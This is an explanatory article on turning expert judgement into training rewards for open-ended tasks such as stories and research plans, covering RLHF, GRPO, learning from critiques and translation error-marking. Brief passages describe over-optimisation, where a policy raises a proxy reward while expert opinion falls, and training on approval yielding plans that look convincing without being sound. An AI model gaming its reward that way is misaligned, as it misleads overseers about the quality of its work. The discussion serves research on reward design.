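# Expert feedback as a training reward for tasks with no automated metric

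## Tasks that no function can score, and how judgement becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. When the task is a mathematics problem with a known answer, or code with unit tests, a program can compute the score. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Much of what people ask of language models can't be scored this way. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites a usage study that puts 56.4% of real use in open-ended work such as creative writing, advice and explanation. For such tasks, the best available judgement often comes from a person who knows the craft, and training on expert feedback tries to turn these judgements into scores for reinforcement learning.

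One task in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) is to write a creative short story of 1,000 words on a topic given in one to five words. A grading program could count the words, catch spelling errors and reject a story that never mentions the topic, but a dull story can pass all these checks. The program could instead compare each story with one by a good author. However, two excellent stories about a lighthouse may not share a single sentence, and *Writing-Zero* (2025) notes that creative writing lacks a definitive reference. The program could also measure features that tend to go with good prose, such as a varied vocabulary. Training would then produce a varied vocabulary whether or not the text was a story, because nothing else would raise the score. An editor can tell after one reading that a story doesn't set up its ending,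 but nobody has written down a procedure that would let a computer detect this for any story on any topic.

Ye and Benton's other task is to write a plan for the best first experiment on a given research proposal. Someone could score a plan by running the experiment and seeing whether they learned anything, but that would take weeks per plan, which is too slow for training.

### What "no automated metric" means

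An automated metric is a function a computer can run to measure how well an output succeeds. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) writes the reward as a function R(x, y) that takes a prompt x and an output y and returns a number between 0 and 1. A task has an automated metric if and only if an available program can compute R without asking anyone, fast and cheaply enough to score every output in a training run, and the people who set the task accept the result as final.

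A language model instructed to grade stories also runs on a computer and returns a number, but it fails the last condition for an automated metric because the trainer sides with a competent editor when the two disagree. By contrast, when a programmer disagrees with a well-made unit test, the programmer's code usually has a bug.

Researchers usually call tasks with no automated metric "non-verifiable". *RLVE* (2025), for example, applies the term to creative writing and deep research, where no algorithm can define the reward. But the term covers at least four situations, and expert feedback is more useful in some than in others.

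For some tasks, a metric exists but is slow or expensive to measure. Examples include planning an experiment and designing a molecule that a laboratory could synthesise and test. The expert's judgement is then a forecast of the measurement, and occasional real measurements can correct the expert. Such forecasts are hard to automate. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes a benchmark of 1,099 research proposals, reconstructed from submissions to a machine-learning conference and labelled with the reviewers' scores for soundness. Twelve leading models rated the proposals too favourably. The reviewers' scores are themselves forecasts, so the result measures the models' agreement with reviewers, not how often the reviewers were right.

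Experts can recognise a successful short story but cannot specify what makes it successful. Expert feedback fits such tasks best because experts only have to recognise success. It relies on what Motwani and colleagues call the generation-verification gap, meaning that judging a good output is easier than producing one. To test for the gap, they have a model write N stories for one prompt, compare every pair, and pick the story that wins most often. The gap exists if the picked story is better on average than a single story from the same model. With two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, the picked story won more than half of its comparisons as soon as N reached 2, and the win rate rose with N and model size. Another language model, GPT-5.2, judged which stories were better, so the experiment shows the gap by a strong model's standards, not by human readers'.

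Experts sometimes disagree about what counts as success. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) reports that human evaluation of creative writing has low agreement between annotators and is expensive. Part of any disagreement is noise. When Ye and Benton used a strong model, Claude Opus 4.1, in place of the human expert to grade the same story repeatedly, its scores out of 100 had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points. Averaging several gradings removes this kind of noise but not differences in taste. Suppose one editor scores three stories 90, 30 and 65, and another scores them 30, 90 and 65. The third story has the highest average, so a model trained on averages will learn to write stories like it, although it is neither editor's favourite. When experts' tastes differ, someone has to decide whose taste the model should learn before their feedback can serve as a reward.

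Finally, the output may be beyond what any expert can judge, such as a research plan with a flaw that no living specialist would notice. Approval then measures how convincing the plan looks, so training on approval produces plans that are convincing but not necessarily sound. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) makes a similar point about non-expert annotators, whose preferences cannot certify expert quality or anything above it. Ye and Benton write that much research on supervising strong models deals with outputs too difficult for any human to judge, and has led to methods such as debate, in which models argue opposite sides before a judge. They instead study outputs that a human could judge well, but that arrive too fast and in too great a number.

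### A query rewrite, a translation and a proof

The definition can classify real tasks in unexpected ways. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) at the investment firm Vanguard train a model to rewrite a user's question into a search query that finds the right documents. They class the task as non-verifiable because only a specialist can tell whether a rewrite reflects regulatory nuance and the firm's own terminology. However, their experiments use Natural Questions, a public collection of questions with known answers, and a program checks whether an answer appears in the first three passages retrieved. The task therefore has an automated metric on that collection. In a firm's own archive, where nobody has marked which document answers which question, the metric would first require expensive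 labelling, so the real task belongs with those that are slow and costly to score.

Their results also suggest that expert judgement can help on a task that a program can already score. Without any rewriting, the first three passages contained an answer for 71.91% of questions. Training on a graded reward computed from retrieval alone left the figure at 71.94%. The team then drew up a rubric (a list of explicit criteria) from experts' comments on about 100 rewrites, and a language model applied it during training to give a second reward. The figure rose to 74.00%, and two other weightings of the rubric gave 73.62% and 73.92%. The gain was small but consistent across the three weightings.

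Programs have scored translations for more than twenty years. BLEU, the best known, counts the words and short phrases that a translation shares with a reference translation. If the reference is "The meeting was put off until Monday", then "The meeting was put off until Sunday" shares six of its seven words with the reference but gives the wrong day. "They postponed the meeting to Monday" shares only three of its six words but is correct. BLEU therefore produces a score without determining whether a translation succeeds. Bilingual experts can judge that, but they cannot reduce their judgement to a formula, and they will disagree about literary texts. *Rewarding Creativity* similarly objects that scores based on word overlap miss coherence and originality in stories.

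Bansal and colleagues list mathematical proofs among the domains where a program can check the answer. That holds for a proof in a formal language such as Lean, whose checker verifies every step. For a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, a mathematician has to read it or someone has to translate it into the formal language first, so the metric exists but is slow. The checker also tests only whether the proof is correct, so people must still judge whether it explains anything and whether the theorem was worth proving.

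### Policy, reward, reward model and judge model

The model being trained is called the policy, a term from older work on control. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains it with a thermostat. The thermostat measures the room's temperature and turns the heater on or off, and its policy is the rule that links the two. It receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise, and over many episodes it settles on a rule that brings more reward. A language model's policy is the same kind of rule on a larger scale. For each prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible output, and training shifts those probabilities. The whole output usually receives one reward, so a 1,000-word story gets a single number.

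In the thermostat's case, the reward is a fixed part of the environment and comes from a thermometer. No instrument measures the quality of a story, so the trainer has to build a substitute, which can be a reward model or a judge model. A reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of the prompt and output into one number. It is trained on examples of human preference. A judge model receives the output with grading instructions and writes a grade, often after some reasoning. Either can provide the proxy reward, an easily computed number used in place of the expert's judgement during training.

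The standard way to put these parts together is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts from a model that already follows instructions, and then goes round a loop:

1. The policy writes several outputs for each of many prompts.
2. People judge the outputs, most often by picking the better of two.
3. The trainer fits a reward model to those judgements.
4. The policy writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm raises the probability of the better ones.
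5. People judge outputs of the changed policy, and the loop begins again.

Lambert uses OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 as the standard example. It used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. The reward model, rather than people, scored the outputs during reinforcement learning. The algorithm therefore maximises the reward minus a penalty, which is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the policy and the model it started as. A large β keeps the policy close to that starting model.

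Repeated feedback matters because the reward model has learned from an earlier policy's outputs. As the policy changes, its text becomes unlike those examples and the reward model's scores become less trustworthy. Eventually the proxy reward keeps rising while the expert's opinion of the outputs falls, which is called over-optimisation. Many RLHF projects collect judgements only once. Ye and Benton train against a judge model, collect fresh feedback on the current policy, update the judge model and repeat the process.

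### From a preference to a number

A person who prefers story A to story B has not given either of them a score. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. It supposes that each output has a hidden score r, and that the chance of preferring A depends only on the difference between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

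Say the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a 73% chance that a person prefers A. With equal scores the chance is 50%, and with a difference of 3 it is 95%.

Training starts with the person's choice and adjusts the reward model's scores to make that choice more likely under the formula. In the code that Lambert prints, the penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If the person chose A, the penalty is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the person chose B, to which the model had given only a 27% chance, the penalty is about 1.31, and the correction to the two scores is larger. After many thousands of pairs, the model can score stories that no person has compared. Adding 10 to every score would change no prediction, so the scores can rank outputs but can't show whether even the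 best one is good.

The optimisation step needs a rule for turning scores into changes in the policy, and a common one is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced. Older methods train a second network, typically as large as the policy itself, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains, by sampling a group of outputs for the same prompt and comparing each with the rest. The result for output i is its advantage:

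A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

where mean and std are the average and the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Let four stories on one topic score 80, 70, 60 and 50. The mean is 65 and the standard deviation 11.2, so the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The algorithm makes the first two stories more probable and the last two less so, the outer ones by more. Every word of a story shares its advantage, good sentences and bad alike. (The values depend slightly on the convention for the standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026) notes. With the version that divides by three instead of four, the best story gets 1.16.)

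If four stories instead score 61, 60, 60 and 59, their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. A one-point lead now produces a larger advantage than a fifteen-point lead did in the other group, because the formula divides by the spread. When a grader's repeated scores for the same story vary by 4 or 5 points, as Ye and Benton's did, a one-point lead means almost nothing, and the policy learns from noise. Some trainers therefore leave out the division. Motwani and colleagues do this, and they also use comparisons instead of absolute scores. A judge model compares each story with every other story in its group, and a story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins.

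If all the rewards in a group are equal, the formula gives 0/0. In practice, a small constant in the denominator makes the advantage zero, so the policy learns nothing from the group. This is common with pass-or-fail rewards. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a hard prompt on which the policy succeeds one time in ten. In a group of eight outputs, the chance that all eight fail is 0.9 to the eighth power, or 43%, and the chance that all eight succeed is negligible. When they scored groups of eight from their own untrained rewriter with a pass-or-fail reward, only 6.5% of the groups contained both passes and failures. This alone justifies finer judgements, since eight failed attempts are seldom equally bad and an expert can usually say which came closest.

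### Why experts cannot grade everything

Having an expert score every output would remove the need for a proxy, but it would be slow and expensive. Suppose a training run needs 100,000 graded outputs and an expert spends 15 minutes on each, enough to read a short story carefully and write down what is wrong with it. The grading would take 25,000 hours, or twelve and a half years for one expert working 2,000 hours a year. At $100 an hour, it would cost $2.5 million for one run on one task.

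The figure of 100,000 is realistic, since Ye and Benton used up to roughly that many graded outputs when they trained directly on the expert's scores to find out how much improvement was possible. They could get that many grades because their "experts" were Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the experiment plans. They describe direct training as impractical for real use.

Hiring more experts shortens the calendar time but does not reduce the total hours of grading. The experts also cannot do all the grading in advance, because each training step needs scores for outputs that the policy has just written. Bansal and colleagues process 64 outputs per step. At 15 minutes per output, one expert would need 16 hours to grade a single step, and even 64 experts working at once would leave the computers waiting 15 minutes before each small update to the policy. Motwani and colleagues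 call human annotation expensive for training on stored data and impractical for training that needs new scores at every step.

A proxy reduces the expert time needed. If experts grade 2,000 outputs and a reward model or judge model scores the other 98,000, the experts need only 500 hours, which a small team can manage in a few weeks. The proxy then has to learn as much as possible from each of those hours, but the standard pipeline wastes much of the experts' knowledge. An expert who spends half an hour on two stories could explain at length why one of them fails, but the pipeline records only a single bit for which story is better.

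## What a critique tells the learner that a score does not

A score from 1 to 10 gives the model at most 3.3 bits of information, and a comparison between two outputs gives at most one. Suppose an editor gives a ghost story 4 out of 10. The ending may be weak, the dialogue stiff or the ghost unnecessary, and the model can only find out which by writing more stories and waiting for more scores. If the editor adds that the first page reveals who the ghost is, leaving the last scene with nothing to reveal, the model knows what to change in this story and what to avoid in others.

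Training on critiques should therefore take fewer expert judgements than training on scores. That claim rests on four premises:

1. The critique carries information about why the output failed.
2. The learner can interpret the critique.
3. The critiques are unbiased, so their errors do not keep pointing towards the same wrong standard.
4. The expert's true standard is among the hypotheses that the learner can entertain.

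### Learning from words when the reward is hidden

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) turns these premises into mathematical assumptions and proves what follows from them. In the paper's setting, a learner makes repeated attempts and receives feedback in words on each. Every attempt also has a reward between 0 and 1, but the learner never sees it. The reward is used only to measure how well the learner did.

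The learner starts with a large set of hypotheses. Each is a text that describes the task fully enough to determine the reward and feedback any output would receive. Two much-shortened hypotheses about the editor might be "the ending should change how the reader understands the opening" and "sentences should be short". A judge model could estimate the reward a story would earn if a hypothesis were true by grading the story against the text of that hypothesis.

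A verifier then checks each hypothesis against an output and the feedback on it, returning 0 if the three are consistent and a penalty of up to 1 if they are not. In the paper's example, a learner bets on a coin that lands heads with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.5. If the learner bets on heads and wins, the verifier rules out a probability of 0 and leaves the other two. A remark that the coin seems to favour tails would rule out 0.5 as well. A hypothesis that passes the verifier may still be false.

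"Unbiased" here means that no hypothesis has a lower penalty than the true one when penalties are averaged over the feedback an output might receive. A single critique can be wrong, or the verifier can misread it, as long as the errors average out.

### The transfer eluder dimension

The number of critiques a learner needs depends on how much each one reveals about the rewards of other outputs. The transfer eluder dimension measures this. It is the length of the longest sequence of outputs in which, for each output, two hypotheses fit the feedback on all earlier outputs but disagree about the reward of that one. If the dimension is small, the learner soon has enough feedback to predict every reward.

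In symbols, let ℓ(a, o, η) be the verifier's penalty for hypothesis η after output a and feedback o, and let r_η(a) be the reward of a under η. An output a depends on earlier outputs a_1, …, a_n, at precision ε, if every pair of hypotheses η and η′ that satisfies

Σ_i ( E[ℓ(a_i, o, η)] − ℓ_min(a_i) ) ≤ ε²

also satisfies |r_η(a) − r_η′(a)| ≤ ε. The average E runs over the feedback that would arise if η′ were true, and ℓ_min is the lowest average penalty that any hypothesis achieves on that feedback. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which no output depends on the ones before it, at some precision no finer than ε. An older measure, the eluder dimension, uses rewards in both conditions. The new one is a "transfer" dimension because the evidence consists of feedback while the quantity to predict is the reward.

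Xu and colleagues work this out for a reasoning problem whose hidden solution has several steps. The reward is 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise. With 5 steps and 10 options per step, the problem is like a five-digit combination lock.

| Feedback on a wrong attempt | 10 options per step | 100 options per step |
|---|---|---|
| "Wrong" | 100,000 | 10,000,000,000 |
| Position of the first error | 50 | 500 |
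| Correction of the first error | 5 | 5 |
| The full solution | constant | constant |

Suppose a problem has five steps, each with ten options, only one of which is right. There are 10⁵ = 100,000 possible solutions, and a score of "wrong" rules out only the one just tried, so an unlucky learner goes through nearly all of them. The critique "the first error is at step 3" confirms steps 1 and 2 and rules out one option for step 3. The learner keeps the first two steps and tries another option for the third. Each step has nine wrong options, so the learner fails at most 5 × 9 = 45 times. A correction gives the right option for a step, so five corrections are enough however many options there are. A learner given a full demonstration only has to copy it.

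These figures are worst-case orders of magnitude that leave out constant factors, so they don't estimate how many expert samples a learner would need. Much of the drop from 100,000 to 50 also comes from the all-or-nothing reward. If the score were the number of correct steps, the learner could change one step at a time, see whether the score rose or fell, and find the solution in fewer than 50 attempts without any explanation. An editor's score out of 100 gives similar partial credit, but noise in the grading would hide the effect of many single changes. A story also has no fixed list of steps that an editor can grade separately, since a new opening may call for a different ending.

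### What the theorem guarantees

Xu and colleagues also give an algorithm, HELiX, that learns from such feedback. It keeps every hypothesis whose average penalty is close to the lowest. If one output is best under all the remaining hypotheses, HELiX chooses it. Otherwise, it chooses the output with the highest reward under any of them. That output either earns a high reward or produces feedback that helps rule out the hypothesis that predicted it.

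The measure of success is regret, the total reward that the learner lost by not choosing the best output every time. Over T attempts, the regret of HELiX grows no faster than

T^(3/4) × (log N)^(1/4) × √d

apart from logarithmic factors, where N counts the meaningfully different hypotheses and d is the transfer eluder dimension. Dividing by T shows that the average loss per attempt shrinks towards zero, which is what researchers mean by "no regret". It shrinks slowly, since halving the bound takes about 16 times as many attempts. If the verifier's penalty is a squared error, about four times as many will do. Cutting d from 100,000 to 50 lowers the bound by a factor of about 45 if nothing else changes.

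Critiques are no harder to learn from than rewards when the feedback is discriminative. Feedback is discriminative if, whenever two hypotheses assign different rewards to an output, feedback on that output also distinguishes them, and does so more clearly as the difference grows. The transfer eluder dimension, with the penalty suitably scaled, is then no larger than the ordinary eluder dimension. A critique that includes a score meets this condition if the verifier can read the score. A comparison does not, because it ranks two outputs without giving the size of the gap between them.

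Feedback that fails the condition can still be easy to learn from. If an expert writes out the best output but reveals nothing about the reward of any other, the dimension can be infinite, even though the learner only has to copy what the expert wrote. The dimension is therefore only an upper bound on how hard learning is.

The team tested HELiX on Battleship and Minesweeper, with a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the learner. In Battleship, the model had 20 turns to sink three hidden ships, and after each shot it received feedback on whether it had hit a ship and, if so, what kind. In Minesweeper, it had 20 turns to uncover every safe square. The baseline model formed one hypothesis and acted on it. With HELiX, the model proposed up to three hypotheses with an action for each, then scored every action under every hypothesis before choosing one. HELiX earned more reward in both games, but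 it processed about four times as much text, so some of the advantage may come from the extra computation.

Both versions received the same feedback, so the experiment compares two ways of using feedback and gives no evidence that critiques work better than scores. Experiments discussed below do test this by training one proxy reward on critiques and another on scores alone. The feedback here came from a program and concerned plain facts, and the model's weights never changed. When the team checked ten Battleship games by hand, the model's candidates included the true hypothesis at about 96% of steps, but a ship's position is much easier to state in a sentence than an editor's standard.

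### Vague critiques

An editor who writes only "this doesn't work" rules out almost no hypothesis, which leaves the learner close to the first row of the table. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) measured how much each further level of detail helps. One model planted an error in each answer, mainly to programming, mathematics and logic questions, and wrote feedback in place of a human user. A second model then revised the answers. The small model Qwen3-8B repaired 49% of the errors with no feedback, 60% when told that a problem existed, 66% with a description of the problem, and 81% with instructions for fixing it. The stronger Gemini 3 Flash repaired 86%, 90%, 93% and 96%, respectively.

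Even the vaguest feedback helped a little, and the weaker model gained more from detail. Detailed feedback has a larger advantage still on problems that a model cannot solve alone. *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the training questions that a model still failed on all four attempts after reinforcement learning, about 29% of the total. When told only that its answer was wrong, the model solved 7% of them, and adding the correct final answer did not help. With step-by-step critiques, it solved 55%, even though only 60% of the critiques, which another model wrote, were valid. The paper uses the combination-lock argument to explain why critiques should also speed up training.

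All these questions have checkable answers, so an editor's detailed remarks on a story could produce a smaller gain. The practical remedy for vague remarks is to design the feedback form so that the expert says where the flaw is and how to fix it.

### Clear critiques that the learner cannot use

A learner may fail to improve even when the expert's feedback is clear. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues gave models up to ten attempts at problems with known answers. After each failure, GPT-4.1 mini, which could see the correct answer, explained the error without giving the answer away. All the models improved, then levelled off below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the feedback. On AIME, a mathematics competition, even the best remained 15 to 25% short. When a model classified the problems that Claude 3.7 never solved, it attributed 63% to 100% of them,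 depending on the test, to Claude ignoring clear and accurate feedback. Overconfidence, familiarity with the subject and the length of the reasoning did not explain why models failed to use the feedback. These models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

A learner can also understand what the expert wants but be unable to produce it. In *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (Li, Jiang and Li, 2026), two models planned trips by working out a user's requirements from feedback. The smaller model, Qwen3-4B, identified all the requirements in 84% of cases, and the larger, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, did so in 86%. However, only 16% of Qwen3-4B's final plans passed every check, compared with 90% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's.

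When a judge model supplies the reward, the judge has to interpret the critique, and the policy may never see it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected cases in which a revision made with feedback fixed the error and one made without feedback did not, then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which was better. It chose the fixed answer in 81% of the small model's cases but only 55% of the stronger model's. A strong judge tends to miss the same errors that a strong model cannot find by itself, so an unaided judge is least reliable where the expert has most to add.

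The judge in that comparison was not given the feedback. When the team told a judge what the repair should be and asked whether an answer contained it, its verdicts agreed well with those of human checkers (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). This suggests that a judge model should be given the expert's critiques when it grades.

### Confident mistakes

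Suppose the editor wrongly complains that the narrator could not have known about the letter, which she reads on page two. A learner that treats every critique as fact will discard good hypotheses because of mistakes like this and never recover them. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise notes that models that learn to revise in line with critiques may come to follow incorrect ones too. HELiX has some protection because it judges hypotheses by their average penalty, so one mistaken critique among many seldom removes the true hypothesis.

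Li and colleagues' algorithm, TRACE, tests each requirement drawn from a critique before adopting it. It produces several outputs that meet the requirement, collects feedback on each, and keeps the requirement only if none of the feedback contradicts it. If the feedback on each output independently has a 40% chance of exposing a false requirement, the chance that the requirement survives five outputs is 0.6⁵, or about 8%.

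On a film-recommendation task with simulated users, TRACE succeeded in 90% of cases, against 23% for the best method that adopted every requirement at once. When the researchers replaced each requirement with a false one half of the time, TRACE still succeeded in 60% of cases and the other method in 8%. However, each test uses another judgement, and critiques were supposed to save judgements. The tests also depend on detecting contradictions reliably. In a variant of TRACE that learned only from contradictions, replacing the rule-based detector with a language model cut the share of runs that found any acceptable recommendation from 57% to 21%.

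The false requirements in this experiment simulated a learner's misreadings of an honest user, so later feedback could expose them. But an editor who wrongly believes that every story needs a twist will repeat the complaint at every test. Xu and colleagues show that if the verifier's penalties are systematically off by Δ, the guarantee worsens by an amount of order √Δ on every attempt, and more feedback from the same source does not remove this error. Only a different source, such as a second expert or a real measurement, can reveal a consistent bias.

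### A true remark about a trivial flaw

"There is a spelling mistake in the third paragraph" can be accurate, clear and unbiased, yet give almost no information about whether the story is good. Hypotheses that differ on plot, character and style all count the mistake as a flaw, so the verifier cannot use this critique to distinguish them. If most critiques are like this, the policy will learn to write dull stories with perfect spelling. Requiring unbiased feedback does not prevent this, because a correct critique can still be unimportant.

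Giving an overall score with the critique solves part of the problem. If the editor mentions only the spelling but gives the story 3 out of 10, the learner can infer that something more serious is wrong. The score makes the feedback what Xu and colleagues call discriminative, so learning from the score and critique together need not be harder than learning from the score alone. The editor could also say which flaw, if fixed, would raise the score most.

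### Taste that the expert cannot explain

An editor may reliably pick the better of two stories and be unable to say why. This need not violate the formal premise that the true standard is among the hypotheses. Xu and colleagues allow a hypothesis to be an array of numbers with instructions for decoding it, so the weights of a reward model would count. But a language model that proposes hypotheses in ordinary sentences will miss a standard that nobody can put into words, and more critiques will not help. TRACE has the same limit, because it searches a fixed list of candidate requirements that is assumed to include the true ones. Pressing the editor for reasons could make things worse by producing confident mistakes.

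The editor can still choose between stories or rewrite a weak paragraph, and neither requires an explanation. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares how far different kinds of feedback narrow down the possible rewards when the teacher may answer only five queries, and finds demonstrations especially powerful. A demonstration is less decisive for a story than for a combination lock, which has only one solution. A rewritten paragraph is one good version among many, and the learner still has to work out which changes mattered. Each comparison conveys less than a demonstration, but comparisons can be used to check the editor's stated criteria. If those criteria fail to predict which stories the editor prefers, they have left out part of the editor's taste.

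## How the feedback form is designed

An expert can judge an output by comparing it with another, rating it, marking its errors, editing it or commenting on it. These forms take different amounts of the expert's time and leave the trainer with different material. Suppose the policy writes this paragraph:

> Mara reached the top of the dark lighthouse and felt very scared. The lamp had not been lit since the keeper drowned. By its bright light she saw a wet coat hanging on the door, still dripping.

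The third sentence contradicts the second, because an unlit lamp gives no light. The first sentence names Mara's fear without making the reader feel it. The dripping coat is the best thing in the paragraph.

### One paragraph judged in five ways

| Form | What the editor has to do | The editor's response | What the trainer can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Read a second version and choose | "This one is better" | Fit a reward model to the choice |
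| Rating | Place the paragraph on a scale | 4 out of 7 | Rescale the number and fit a reward model to it, or use it directly as the reward |
| Marked errors | Highlight each error and label its category and severity | "By its bright light": continuity, major. "felt very scared": style, minor | Add up the weights of the errors, or give each word its own reward |
| Edit | Write a better version | "By the beam of her torch she saw a wet coat hanging on the door, still dripping" | Train the policy to imitate the edit, or treat the edit as preferred to the original |
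| Comment | Explain the judgement | "If the lamp really is lit, that's the most frightening thing in the room and Mara should notice it. If it isn't, give her a torch. Keep the coat." | Show it to a judge model, or turn it into criteria |

The result of a comparison depends on the other version. If Mara gets scared on the stairs and goes home in the second version, the editor will choose the first because of the coat. Training then makes the first version more likely, including its contradiction. The number of comparisons also grows quickly, since five outputs need five ratings but have ten possible pairs.

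A rating can show that every output in a group is poor, which a comparison can't. However, the editor has to decide what a 4 means and apply it consistently across hundreds of paragraphs. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), people rated a small model's answers from 1 to 7. About 80% of the answers scored above 4, and many received a 7. Ratings this close together barely separate a good answer from a very good one.

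Marked errors show where the paragraph went wrong. If a major error counts for 5 penalty points and a minor one for 1, the paragraph receives 6. But the coat does nothing to improve the score, and a dull paragraph with no errors would receive a perfect 0. This matters more for fiction than for translation, where most of the job is to avoid errors. A form for stories should therefore let the editor mark strengths as well.

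An edit takes more effort because the editor has to write, but it produces an unusually informative pair, since the original and the edit differ only where the editor changed something. The number of changed words would be a poor reward. Replacing "its bright light" with "the beam of her torch" changes a few words and fixes the worst flaw, while a cosmetic rewrite of the first sentence could change more words.

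An edit also doesn't explain why each change was made, so some projects combine edits with other kinds of feedback. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026), annotators highlighted the errors in a translation, corrected it with as few changes as possible and could add a comment. For NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data (2025), some people commented on model responses and others edited the responses to follow the comments. NVIDIA used the data to train one model to write feedback and another to revise responses based on that feedback.

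Of the five responses, only the comment covers both possible repairs and identifies what the policy should keep. It is also the only one that needs a model to interpret it before a computer can use it.

### When ratings and comparisons disagree

Different forms of feedback can disagree about the same answers, so a trainer can't choose among the five on cost alone. Bansal, Dang and Grover collected ratings and comparisons independently for the same answers, then converted the ratings into comparisons, so that an answer rated 5 beat one rated 4 and equal ratings made a tie. Across 500 pairs judged by people, the two forms agreed only 40.6% of the time. With GPT-3.5 as the annotator, the figure was 42%.

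Most of the mismatches between the two forms involved a tie. In 45% of the human pairs, one form produced a tie and the other a preference. In 14.2%, they produced opposite preferences.

People also disagree when they fill in the same form. The team compared one person's choices with the majority choice of three others, gave half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Under the same rule, ratings and comparisons agreed 63.1% of the time, so changing the form altered the verdicts about as much as changing the person did.

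Some of the disagreement still came from the feedback form. The researchers asked annotators to explain a few of their judgements. In one case, annotators who compared two answers preferred the one packed with information and found the other dull, while those who rated each answer separately marked the first one down for being too dense and for straying from the instructions.

The form of feedback also affected how much training seemed to help. The team trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, using feedback from GPT-3.5 instead of people. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 answers from the small model, and people judged the picks against answers from an older OpenAI model.

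When the judges compared answers, the small model alone won 33.9% of the time. Using a reward model to pick answers raised this to 39.2% when the reward model was trained on ratings and 45.1% when it was trained on comparisons. When the judges rated the answers instead, the gains were 5 points with training on ratings and 4.3 with training on comparisons, so the large advantage of comparisons disappeared. A trainer who uses the same form of feedback for training and evaluation may therefore overestimate the improvement.

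### MQM, a form for marking translation errors

Translators have a well-developed form for marking errors called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which came out of two European Union projects between 2012 and 2018. MQM is a general framework that each user adapts. Freitag, Foster and colleagues produced a version at Google in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), and *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) still treats its weights as standard.

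A professional translator reads a document one segment at a time, where a segment is one or more sentences. The translator highlights each error and chooses a category:

| Category | Kinds of error |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Added information, omission, mistranslation, text left untranslated |
| Fluency | Punctuation, spelling, grammar, wrong level of formality, inconsistency, garbled characters |
| Terminology | Term wrong for the context, term used inconsistently |
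| Style | Awkward wording |
| Locale convention | Wrong format for addresses, currency, dates, names, telephone numbers or times |
| Other | Anything else |
| Source error | A mistake in the original text |
| Non-translation | A segment too garbled for the translator to identify separate errors |

The translator also chooses a severity. A major error may mislead the reader because it significantly changes the meaning or appears in a prominent place. A minor error is noticeable but doesn't mislead. "Neutral" is for remarks that reflect only the translator's own preference.

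A major error adds 5 points to a segment's score, a minor error adds 1 and a neutral remark adds 0. Minor punctuation errors add only 0.1, because they seldom affect meaning and a program can easily fix them. A non-translation adds 25. The translator marks at most the five worst errors, so 25 is the highest possible score for a segment. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best combined a stable ranking of translation systems with the ability to tell them apart. They left out the "critical" severity found in many versions of MQM because they expected annotators to disagree about it.

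Suppose a system has to translate the German sentence "Die Ärztin verschob die Operation auf Dienstag, weil der Patient Fieber hatte", which means that the doctor postponed the operation until Tuesday because the patient had a fever. The system writes: "The doctor cancelled the operation on Tuesday , because the patient have fever." One annotator's form might look like this:

| Marked text | Category | Severity | Points |
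|---|---|---|---|
| "cancelled" | Accuracy: mistranslation | Major | 5 |
| "have fever" | Fluency: grammar | Minor | 1 |
| Space before the comma | Fluency: punctuation | Minor | 0.1 |
| **Total** | | | **6.1** |

A second annotator overlooks the stray space and gives 6 points. A third marks the same errors as the first, but also counts "on" as a major mistranslation, because the translation says the operation will take place on Tuesday, and gives 11.1. The segment's score is the average, (6.1 + 6 + 11.1) / 3 = 7.7. Lower scores are better, so a trainer would reverse the sign to use the score as a reward.

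The third annotator's score shows how much the total depends on where one error ends and the next begins. Under the guidelines, annotators record two mistranslated words as two errors, but only the worst error when several fall in one stretch of text. Annotators also differ in strictness. In the Chinese-to-English part of the study, the most lenient of six professionals gave an average of 3.50 penalty points per segment and the strictest gave 6.27, although their workloads were similar.

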